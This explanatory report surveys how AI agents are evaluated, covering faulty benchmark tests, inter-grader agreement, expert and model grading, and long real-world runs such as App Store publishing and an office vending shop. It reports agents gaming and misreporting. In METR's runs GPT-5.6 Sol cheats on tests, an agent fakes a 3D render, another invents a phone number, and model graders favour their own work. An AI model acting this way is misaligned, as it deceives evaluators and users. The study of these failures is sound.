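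The model improved on every outside benchmark, including the two about software. It also worked differently on SWE-Bench Pro, where the share of runs that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3% and the average code change shrank from 416 added lines to 112. Testing wasn't part of the training reward, so the model seems to have developed a general habit of checking its work.

But the gain was largest on tasks from the training collection, more than three times the average gain elsewhere. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, but it fits Kwa's view that models become especially good at the kinds of tasks they train on. Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once, and some gains are small. On Terminal-Bench 2, the gain amounts to two or three of the 89 tasks.

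All five outside benchmarks are also scored automatically, so the results show that skills can transfer from one gradable task to another. Kwa is concerned about work that code can't score. If he is right, the gap between test scores and human verdicts should grow as companies do more of this training. METR's maintainer study weakly supports this prediction. The models' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but the uncertainty was large. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year and was indistinguishable from zero.

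Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its Capabilities Index. Kwa's argument predicts this result, but messiness and unstated requirements could also produce it.

Training on gradable tasks seems to build some general skill, but probably less than the scores on those tasks suggest. METR notes that the gap could shrink if models become good enough at judging subjective work to provide the training rewards themselves.

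### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a carefully checked version of an older benchmark. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. For the next year and a half, companies reported their scores on it when they announced new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

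By then the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned.
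- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the instructions hadn't asked for, as with the mathematical function.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, only 3 points above the record at the time. Much of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in problems that a model could hardly solve by good work alone.

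However, models could solve some of the benchmark's problems from memory, because the problems and their solutions come from public projects that many companies use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required an option whose name the instructions didn't state, and the model recalled the name from a later version of the software. When OpenAI questioned models from three companies, including its own, all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions.

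Faulty tests lower a score and memorized solutions raise it, so the two errors can partly cancel, but nobody can tell by how much. Models that have seen more of the answers also gain an advantage over the others.

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which seemed to have less of a memorization problem. Less than five months later, on July 8, 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after finding that almost 30% of the tests were broken, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Mehta and colleagues' gain on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore less certain than it looks, although the same faults affected the model before and after training.

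The Decoder traces the faults to the use of tasks from real software projects. Programmers usually write a project's tests to confirm that one particular solution works, and have no reason to allow for every other solution. The task is realistic, but the tests can be a poor way to score someone else's attempt. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. Cognition still starts from real projects but corrects what it takes from them. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project merged.

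### Runs in which the agent cheats

Good tests can still give a wrong result if an agent finds a way around them. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

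The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time METR found with this suite. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

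Counting a run in which the agent cheated as a failure may understate its ability, because the agent might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Excluding such runs left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

Counting cheating as failure is the most sensible way to estimate how much work the model will complete, because an employer gains nothing from a faked result. But the 11-hour figure may understate what the model could do if it tried. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

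METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can also affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different horizons from the same model and the same tasks. Designers can prevent some cheating by keeping the scoring out of the agent's reach, as Epoch AI did in MirrorCode.

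## When people or models grade the work

Keeping the scoring code out of an agent's reach only helps when code can score the work. A logo, a market report or a legal memo can be good in many ways, so someone has to judge it. Maintainers have judged code that had passed its tests, METR's staff have judged AI-designed evaluations, and researchers have judged agents' attempts to replicate the researchers' own studies.

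When people or models grade an agent's work, the score depends on who grades, what they see and what question they answer. A grader who spends ten minutes looking for a reason to reject the work may reach a different verdict from an expert who spends an hour comparing two versions of it. Outsiders can't repeat either judgment by running a script, so they need to know how often a second grader would agree with the first.

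### Agreement between graders

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It can be misleading when nearly all the work is bad, because two graders who fail almost everything will usually agree even if neither can recognize good work. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both graders gave their verdicts at random but kept their own overall pass rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

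Suppose two graders judge 100 pieces of work from weak agents and then 100 from stronger ones:

| | Weak agents | Stronger agents |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass the work | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first grader passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second grader passes it | 5 | 5 |
| Both graders fail it | 85 | 45 |
| **Raw agreement** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Agreement expected by chance** | **82%** | **50%** |
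| **Kappa** | **0.44** | **0.80** |

With the weak agents, each grader passes 10% of the work. By chance, both would pass a piece 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would fail it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time. They actually agree 90% of the time, which is 8 points above chance out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.44. Both graders passed only 5 of the 15 pieces that at least one of them passed.

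Even a high kappa shows only that graders are consistent. Two graders who both overlook the same error will agree perfectly about it.

### Whether a client would accept the work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, mostly past work they bought from professionals on the marketplace Upwork. The projects cover fields including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5 hours.

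The agent gets the client's brief and the input files. A grader compares the agent's work with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The work must also satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's version. Three people grade each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Graders can also reach an overall verdict quickly, because they can stop after finding a serious fault. Each verdict took 11.4 minutes on average, so three verdicts on each of the 240 projects take about 137 hours.

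Even with human graders, the benchmark couldn't include every kind of work. It leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and back-end programming, which graders couldn't easily assess on the web platform they used.

The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is little evidence that they could recognize acceptable work, because even the best agent passed only 2.5% of the projects. Two graders who each passed 3% of the work at random would agree 94.2% of the time.

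The graders were probably right about most of the failures, which were often obvious. Mazeika and colleagues report that 17.6% of the agents' deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. One agent submitted an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one. The passes were less certain, so the researchers rechecked them all, which was manageable when the best agent had about six.

Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

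Some of the increase comes from better set-ups. For the 15.8% result, the Center for AI Safety gave the agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized its drafts. It also let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. Rerunning an older model with the same set-up would show how much of the increase came from the models themselves.

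At 41.3%, an agent passes about 99 projects, so the graders' judgment matters much more. If graders still agreed 94.4% of the time, as they did in 2025, kappa would be about 0.88, strong evidence of consistency. But Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, so the 2025 agreement rate can't support the 2026 scores. They suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time, which would make the benchmark more expensive.

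As in video understanding, the time a project takes a person is a poor guide to its difficulty for agents, because their success rate doesn't fall on projects that take people longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't calculate a time horizon from these projects.

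### Blind comparison by experts

In OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts choose between pieces of work without being told who made them. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

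An expert in the same occupation sees the request and the reference files, then ranks at least two unlabeled deliverables. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at launch, 47.6%.

Grading this way takes far more labour than grading the Remote Labor Index, although the tasks are shorter. Each comparison took over an hour. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Testing one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time, roughly one person's working year. A grader can reject a corrupted video in a minute, but has to read two competent reports closely to decide which is better.

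Even with that much time, the experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a winner and the other called a tie. If a model wins about half its comparisons, graders would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so the agreement corrected for chance would be about 0.42. Weaker models lose more often, which raises the agreement expected by chance, so the corrected figure across all the models is probably lower.

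That is poor reliability for a single verdict, but the benchmark uses nearly 2,000 comparisons, so random disagreements largely cancel. Preferences that most experts share, such as a liking for well-designed slides, still affect the overall result.

The experts could also sometimes guess which model had done the work. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. OpenAI removed such clues from the file names but left the text and style alone, because changing them would have changed the work being judged.

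GDPval's tasks leave out much of what makes a job hard. The prompt supplies the full context, and the agent has one attempt and can't ask questions. On an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, cites a colleague's comparison with agents that can fix bugs, which have transformed programmers' days without replacing programmers. He expects a high GDPval score to mean something similar for other office work.

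### Rubrics applied by a model

Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, took a third approach and broke the judgment into small questions that a model can answer. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), professionals acted out 33 projects in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. For five to ten days, they took roles such as partner or analyst, exchanged emails and produced spreadsheets and reports, while one of them played the customer. Experts then used the resulting files, an average of 166 per project, to write 480 tasks that each take a professional one to two hours.

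For each task, an expert lists one to ten criteria that the answer must meet, about four on average. In a legal task, one criterion might be that the answer identifies the contract clause that a data breach violated.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash checks one criterion at a time. It receives the task, the agent's answer and a record of the files the agent changed, but not the steps the agent took. This keeps grading cheap, but the grader can't distinguish a correct figure the agent calculated from one it guessed.

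To test the grader, experts made 747 of the same judgments without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 736 (98.5%), of which 208 were criteria the agent had met and 528 were ones it hadn't. Chance would have produced about 59% agreement, so kappa was about 0.96.

Small errors add up when an answer must meet every criterion. The grader wrongly rejected 1.9% of the criteria that agents had met. If its errors are independent, it would wrongly fail about 7% of perfect answers to tasks with four criteria. An agent that should score 25% would score about 23%. The effect is similar for every agent, so it affects absolute scores more than rankings.

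The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also the best agent, passing 24.0% of tasks, so it was grading its own work. Vidgen and colleagues found that it wrongly accepted one criterion in the 84 test-set judgments of its own work, a rate similar to that for the other agents. This is reassuring, but 84 judgments are too few to rule out a bias of a few percentage points, and Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-5.2 by only one point, a difference that wasn't statistically significant anyway.

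How the experts wrote the tasks may have affected the ranking more. They could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and make the tasks harder in response. All three models later scored about 18%, below Gemini 3 Flash, the lighter model in the same family as Gemini 3 Pro. Favouring tasks that those three models failed would tend to produce this result, but the models may also have been weaker at this kind of work.

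Mercor published the tasks, rubrics, reference answers and software, so outsiders can inspect them and rerun the test without hiring experts. Mercor itself could quickly retest Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic re-released it with a new cybersecurity filter. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model scored about 10 points lower on Mercor's software benchmark and essentially the same on professional-services tasks. But developers may end up training on the published answers. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping 230 of their 240 projects private.

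Shared rubrics don't guarantee comparable scores. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) used APEX-Agents to compare ways of giving agents access to software. Its scores aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard because it used each model's default reasoning effort and an older version of the environment.

The rubrics also favour work with a definite answer. Of the 480 tasks, 422 require only a written message, although bankers and consultants spend much of their time on spreadsheets and slides. The three leading agents did worse on the 58 tasks that required a file. Mercor turned off web search to keep the test reproducible. So APEX-Agents has a realistic setting, but its tasks cover a narrower range of work than the people who built it had done themselves.

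### How the question changes the score

The three benchmarks contain different tasks, so their scores can't show directly how much the grading question matters. A small example can. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten projects. Agent A does four perfectly and meets only 20% of the criteria on each of the other six. Agent B meets 80% of the criteria on all ten, but makes one serious mistake each time. Graders prefer A's perfect work and B's nearly finished work:

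| Question | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Would a client accept the work? | 40% | 0% |
| Which agent's work is better? | Wins 4 | Wins 6 |
| What share of the criteria does the work meet? | 52% | 80% |

As with partial credit on machine-scored tasks, the better agent depends on whether the user wants finished work or plans to correct it.

On APEX-Agents, grading by tasks passed instead of criteria met changed the scores but not the order of the eight agents. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on average but passed only 24.0% of the tasks. The order did change when Vidgen and colleagues counted a task as solved if the agent passed it at least once in eight attempts. GPT-5.2 then led with 40.0%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash with 36.7%. That measure suits a user who can recognize a correct answer among several wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash passed only 13.4% of tasks in all eight attempts.

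Real graders can also prefer work they wouldn't accept. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had agents turn 33 website designs into working code. An expert compared the results side by side and separately rated their quality. Only 60% of the winning websites passed, and even a passing website could need another round of engineering work, so a website could win its comparison without being ready to publish.

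Epoch AI's tests on its own work show a similar gap between meeting criteria and meeting a professional standard. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a rubric, but none of the models in Hong's later test met the standard for an Epoch employee. An employer can't publish an article that is only two-thirds done, so a score of 65% doesn't mean a model can do two-thirds of an employee's job.

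### When a model can replace an expert

A model grader costs far less than 2,000 hours of expert time and made almost no mistakes on APEX-Agents. The evidence for model graders is much worse on less definite questions.

OpenAI trained a model to make the same comparisons as GDPval's experts. The model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Chance accounts for much of both figures. If chance agreement is 50%, the corrected figures are about 0.31 for the model and 0.42 for the experts, so the model's agreement beyond chance is about a quarter lower than the experts'.

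The GDPval grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because of practical limits. For example, the grader couldn't go online, run programming languages other than Python, or reliably interpret sounds other than speech. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts and doesn't treat the model as a full substitute.

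Many GDPval scores in the news come from GDPval-AA, a variant in which the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaces the expert graders with a model. The 66% agreement with experts is for OpenAI's grader judging models from 2025, so it doesn't show how well another grader judges current models. A GDPval-AA score also isn't the rate at which professionals prefer a model's work.

The Center for AI Safety found out what can happen when a grader meets newer models. It built an agent that opened both versions of a Remote Labor Index project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted the grader's threshold so that its average matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, then used it on two models it had never seen:

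| Models | Human graders | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used for calibration | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Even if the grader recognized every acceptable project GPT-5.5 produced, it must also have accepted at least 12% of the unacceptable ones. The newer models produced work that looked better but had faults the grader couldn't find. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A grader could notice this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shapes, and agents still struggle to operate 3D software.

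The model grader ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could use it to choose between two versions of an agent, but an economist who used it to estimate how much freelance work agents can do would be off by a factor of two or three. Its ranking may also stop matching people's if models keep getting better at producing work that only looks finished.

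Gupta and Chandwani's results show why agreement between several model graders isn't enough. Models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI scored how agents worked on website projects. Their average kappa was 0.46 with criteria written by a model and 0.60 with criteria written by engineers. The engineers' version also had four sets of criteria instead of eight, so the engineers' expertise may not explain all of the improvement.

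Agreement was highest (0.67) on whether the agent had checked that its website worked, which leaves visible evidence, and lowest (0.34) on the structure of the code. On individual websites, however, the models' scores hardly matched the human expert's ratings. Kappa was 0.06 for the scores of how the agents worked and 0.08 for a separate model's scores of the finished websites, both close to what chance would produce. The ratings came from only one expert, whose taste may have been unusual.

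The average scores were more useful, since the models and the expert both ranked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, last of the three. On a second set of tasks, making educational videos and presentations, people rated Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex equally, while a model rated Gemini CLI clearly higher. Gupta and Chandwani suspect the model gave too much weight to polish and too little to accuracy.

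A model grader can probably stand in for an expert when each question has a definite answer and experts have checked a good sample of its grades. When the grader judges overall quality, it is safer to use it only for rough rankings. In both cases, evaluators should repeat the expert check on every new generation of models, especially on work near the pass mark, because a grader that reliably detects corrupted files may miss a convincing fake. Using a grader from a different company than the agent also reduces the risk that a model favours its own work.

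Developers can also train against a model grader, as they can against a code grader. Vidgen and colleagues point out that the share of criteria met is a useful training signal because it rewards partial progress. But if a grader overrates polish, training on its scores will teach models to produce more polish.

### Cheaper ways to use experts

Much of an expert grader's time goes into understanding the task. Evaluators could save most of it by asking someone who has just done the same work. One proposal is for engineers to create test tasks as part of their normal jobs:

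1. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the project and writes a short note about the goal.
2. The engineer does the work as usual and saves the result.
3. A model turns the note into instructions that an agent could follow, and drafts criteria for grading. The engineer checks both.
4. An agent attempts the task from the saved starting point.
5. The engineer, or a model using the criteria, decides whether the agent's work could have replaced the engineer's own.

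The hope is that each verdict would take the engineer less than 5% of the time needed to create the task. If the work took 20 hours, a verdict would take up to an hour, and the engineer could grade 20 attempts in the time the original work took. A GDPval comparison takes more than a seventh of the time needed for the task. Clear failures would take less time to grade than borderline cases, so grading would take longer as agents improved.

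This method would also cover work that benchmarks usually leave out because it is hard to check, and the human completion time would take almost no extra work to obtain. But the engineer would know which version was the agent's, and might prefer an approach that resembled their own. Their memory would also fade, so grading a new model a year later would take longer. The model also writes the full instructions after the work is done, so the instructions may include things the engineer had to discover along the way, which would make the task easier than the real job.

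Epoch AI tried a small, informal version of this in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks that he and his colleagues had done, and Hong and colleagues recount that the agents failed all three. Ho knew what good work looked like, but nobody else could repeat his grading, and three tasks are too few to compare models. The proposal for engineers would work better if many people contributed tasks and a second person graded some of the results.

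Evaluators can also use existing systems for judging people, as they did for AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Burnham explains in the Epoch AI podcast that Google submitted its solutions anonymously. Two judges mark each solution using detailed rubrics, which they extend when contestants try something unexpected, and they defend their marks in discussion with others.

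The judges didn't know they were marking a machine's work, and the human contestants provided a baseline under the same rules. Google didn't have to recruit graders or invent a standard, and mathematicians already trusted the existing one. Burnham considers the contest an excellent benchmark that few people recognized as one.

The drawback is that the organizers decide when the test takes place and how many problems it has. The Olympiad is held once a year, so a company with a new model in September has to wait for the next one or hire its own judges. Each contest has only six problems, so a single one also provides little evidence about small differences between models.

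Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski suggest extending the idea to short-story competitions and scientific peer review. Adamczewski imagines reviewers spending 5% or 10% of their reviewing time on papers by AI, perhaps with AI companies paying for it. Many fields are already short of reviewers, so without payment and a limit on submissions, such tests would leave less time for reviewing papers by people. Anonymous submission works only if the organizers agree to it beforehand, because judges who discover they have been grading a company's product for free may not volunteer again.

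Companies judge work in many ways that outsiders never see. Burnham gives the example of a senior insurance adjuster whose job is to approve reports by junior ones. If an agent wrote some of the reports, the adjuster's decisions would test it realistically at little extra cost. But the reports would contain customers' private details, so the insurer could probably publish only the approval rate, and outsiders would have to trust that figure.

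## Single long runs in real settings

An insurer's approval rate would tell outsiders how often an agent's reports were good enough, but not what went wrong with the rest. Some researchers do the reverse. They give an agent one long job in a real setting, study what it does, and publish a detailed account instead of a rate. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call these open-world evaluations and identify them by five criteria:

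| Criterion | Typical agent benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A closed test environment | Live users, services or platforms |
| Length | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work |
| Number of tasks | Dozens or hundreds | One or a few |
| Human help | Only to set up the environment | Also during the run, for obstacles unrelated to the ability under test |
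| Method of assessment | An average score | Close study of the agent's logs |

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five criteria. Anthropic's experiment in which agents built a compiler ran in a closed environment, but Kapoor and colleagues include it because it was one long task that people assessed by studying the results. They exclude real work that nobody documents systematically, since outsiders can't tell what the agent contributed.

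The criteria suit the purpose of an open-world evaluation, which is to find the most an agent can do when it has enough money and someone can remove incidental obstacles. Most benchmarks instead measure how often an agent succeeds on average. For example, a website may stop an agent with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the agent would fail that task, but in a single long run a person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue.

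### Taking an app through Apple's review

In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because they were mainly interested in the steps that surround programming. The agent had to obtain the certificates that identify an app's developer, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public web page, complete Apple's questionnaires, and deal with any objections from Apple's reviewers. The experiment would succeed if the app was published. The researchers also counted how often the agent needed help it should have been able to do without.

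The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It ran on a virtual Mac with administrator rights and could see the screen and control the mouse. It also had Gmail, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The researchers told the agent that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. It could hand obstacles such as CAPTCHAs to a person without penalty. Apple's rules required a person to set up the developer account and release the finished app.

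Two earlier dry runs exposed several faults in the scaffold. Both stopped before submission so that trial apps wouldn't add to Apple's review queue. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model fees.

In the main run, the agent took 45 minutes and about $25 to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. It then waited ten days for Apple's decision. The researchers had set it to wake every 5 minutes to check for news, instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. The whole run cost $991, of which about $966 was spent during the wait.

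During the wait, the agent began delegating the checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, although nobody had asked it to save money. This cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the original rate would have cost $8,400.

People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it. It asked for help, then found a stored key that let it carry on.

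Nobody noticed the agent's other error at the time, so nobody intervened. When filling in Apple's form, the agent made up a phone number. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers discovered the invented number only when they reviewed the logs. Their rules may have contributed, because the agent lost credit for asking questions and so had a reason to guess.

The published app works, but its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. Apple's approval is a real but fairly low standard of success.

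This one success proves that an agent could complete the whole process with this set-up, since it could hardly have passed so many linked steps by luck. But it gives very little information about how often an agent would succeed. With one success in one attempt, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. The run also left one important step untested, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections and the agent never had to handle a rejection.

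The missing success rate matters less to Apple than to a company that would need to know how likely an agent is to release its app by a deadline. Even if a spammer's agent got only one app in ten approved, at $25 an attempt each published app would cost about $250, plus the cost of checking for Apple's decisions, which could be small with less frequent checks. Apple therefore had reason to prepare even if the agent had been lucky, and the researchers warned it four weeks before they published.

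### Research graded by the people who had already done it

A failure in a single run is harder to interpret than a success, because a better scaffold or a bigger budget might have changed the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where they gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

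One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data makes the model less accurate, but not when the data changes harmlessly. Neither paper was online, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

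Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, had six days for each question, $3,000 for model fees, separate credits for specialised chips, and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then reviewed each paper as they would a conference submission, with written comments and scores:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
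| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| **Overall (out of 6)** | **2, reject** | **1, strong reject** |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

In the alarm paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The other paper drew criticism because the agent had picked five traits by hand and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each. It had also trained the model on text full of such words, so the measure could overstate the agent's control over the traits.

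Kirgis and colleagues chose the original authors as judges because ordinary conference review is unreliable. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only those accepted. The original authors had spent months on the same questions and could see exactly where the agents went wrong.

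The reviewers weren't neutral. They were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. This would matter a great deal if the papers had been close to acceptance, but the reviewers named concrete faults, many of which the agents' own AI reviewer had already raised. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, although it might have rejected good papers too.

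The agents did all the engineering. They repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments, and collected outside reviews by email. People fixed one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but none did.

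The logs show where the research itself went wrong. The agent working on personality traits planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. After bad reviews, both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the failures.

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. Its experiments were again too small to support its conclusions, and it contributed nothing new. Because a second model and scaffold failed in similar ways, OpenClaw is less likely to be the cause, but two research questions are too few to represent AI research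 in general.

The logs also don't show why the agents behaved as they did. The co-authors agree on what happened but disagree about whether it reflects a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to get locked into an early idea. The explanation matters for predicting how soon agents will overcome these failures.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Researchers have tested agents on running the same small vending business in a simulation and in an office. In the simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Its score is its final net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the money still in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold stock.

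A model writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real companies. A formula calculates how much customers buy. Each product has a usual price, a usual level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, raising the price by 10% cuts sales by about 15%. The formula then adjusts for the weather, day of the week, month and variety of products, and adds random variation.

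Backlund and Petersson ran every model five times under the same rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, finished with an average of $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. It was less dependable than its average suggested, and a single run could have made it look either successful or unsuccessful. The comparison with people was much weaker because it relied on one person, who played for five hours and finished with $844.

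Andon Labs, which built the simulation, then helped Anthropic set up a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack for about a month in 2025.

| | Vending-Bench | The office shop |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula | Anthropic employees |
| Suppliers | A model that writes emails | Andon Labs staff |
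| Physical work | Simulated | Andon Labs staff |
| Repeats | Five runs per model | One continuous run |
| Main result | Net worth | Profits, losses and a record of incidents |

The biggest difference was that real customers could talk to the agent. A simulated customer who finds a price too high buys less, but Anthropic's employees persuaded the agent to issue discount codes and give away items, including a tungsten cube. It offered a 25% staff discount even though almost all its customers were staff. When an employee pointed this out, it said it would stop offering discounts, but it resumed within days. It also passed up easy profits. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

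For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. In a simulation that replaced the customers with a formula, the same error could have gone unnoticed, because the formula would work without payment instructions.

Agents can also behave strangely in simulation. In one simulated run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had closed and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. In the real office shop, the later model promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Repeated simulations are probably better than a single real run for measuring how often such breakdowns happen.

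The shop was also less realistic than it looked. Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler, and the agent's emails never reached the outside world. The customers worked for an AI company and immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, which most customers elsewhere wouldn't do. This made the shop a good test of resistance to manipulation but a poor guide to how much money the agent would make in other shops.

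By December 2025, the business's weekly losses had mostly stopped, according to the second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). But Anthropic had made many changes at once, including newer models, rewritten instructions, tools for tracking costs and customers, and a second agent as chief executive. The employees had also grown tired of haggling. Nobody can tell from the profits how much of the improvement came from better models, whereas in a simulation researchers can change only the model and run it again.

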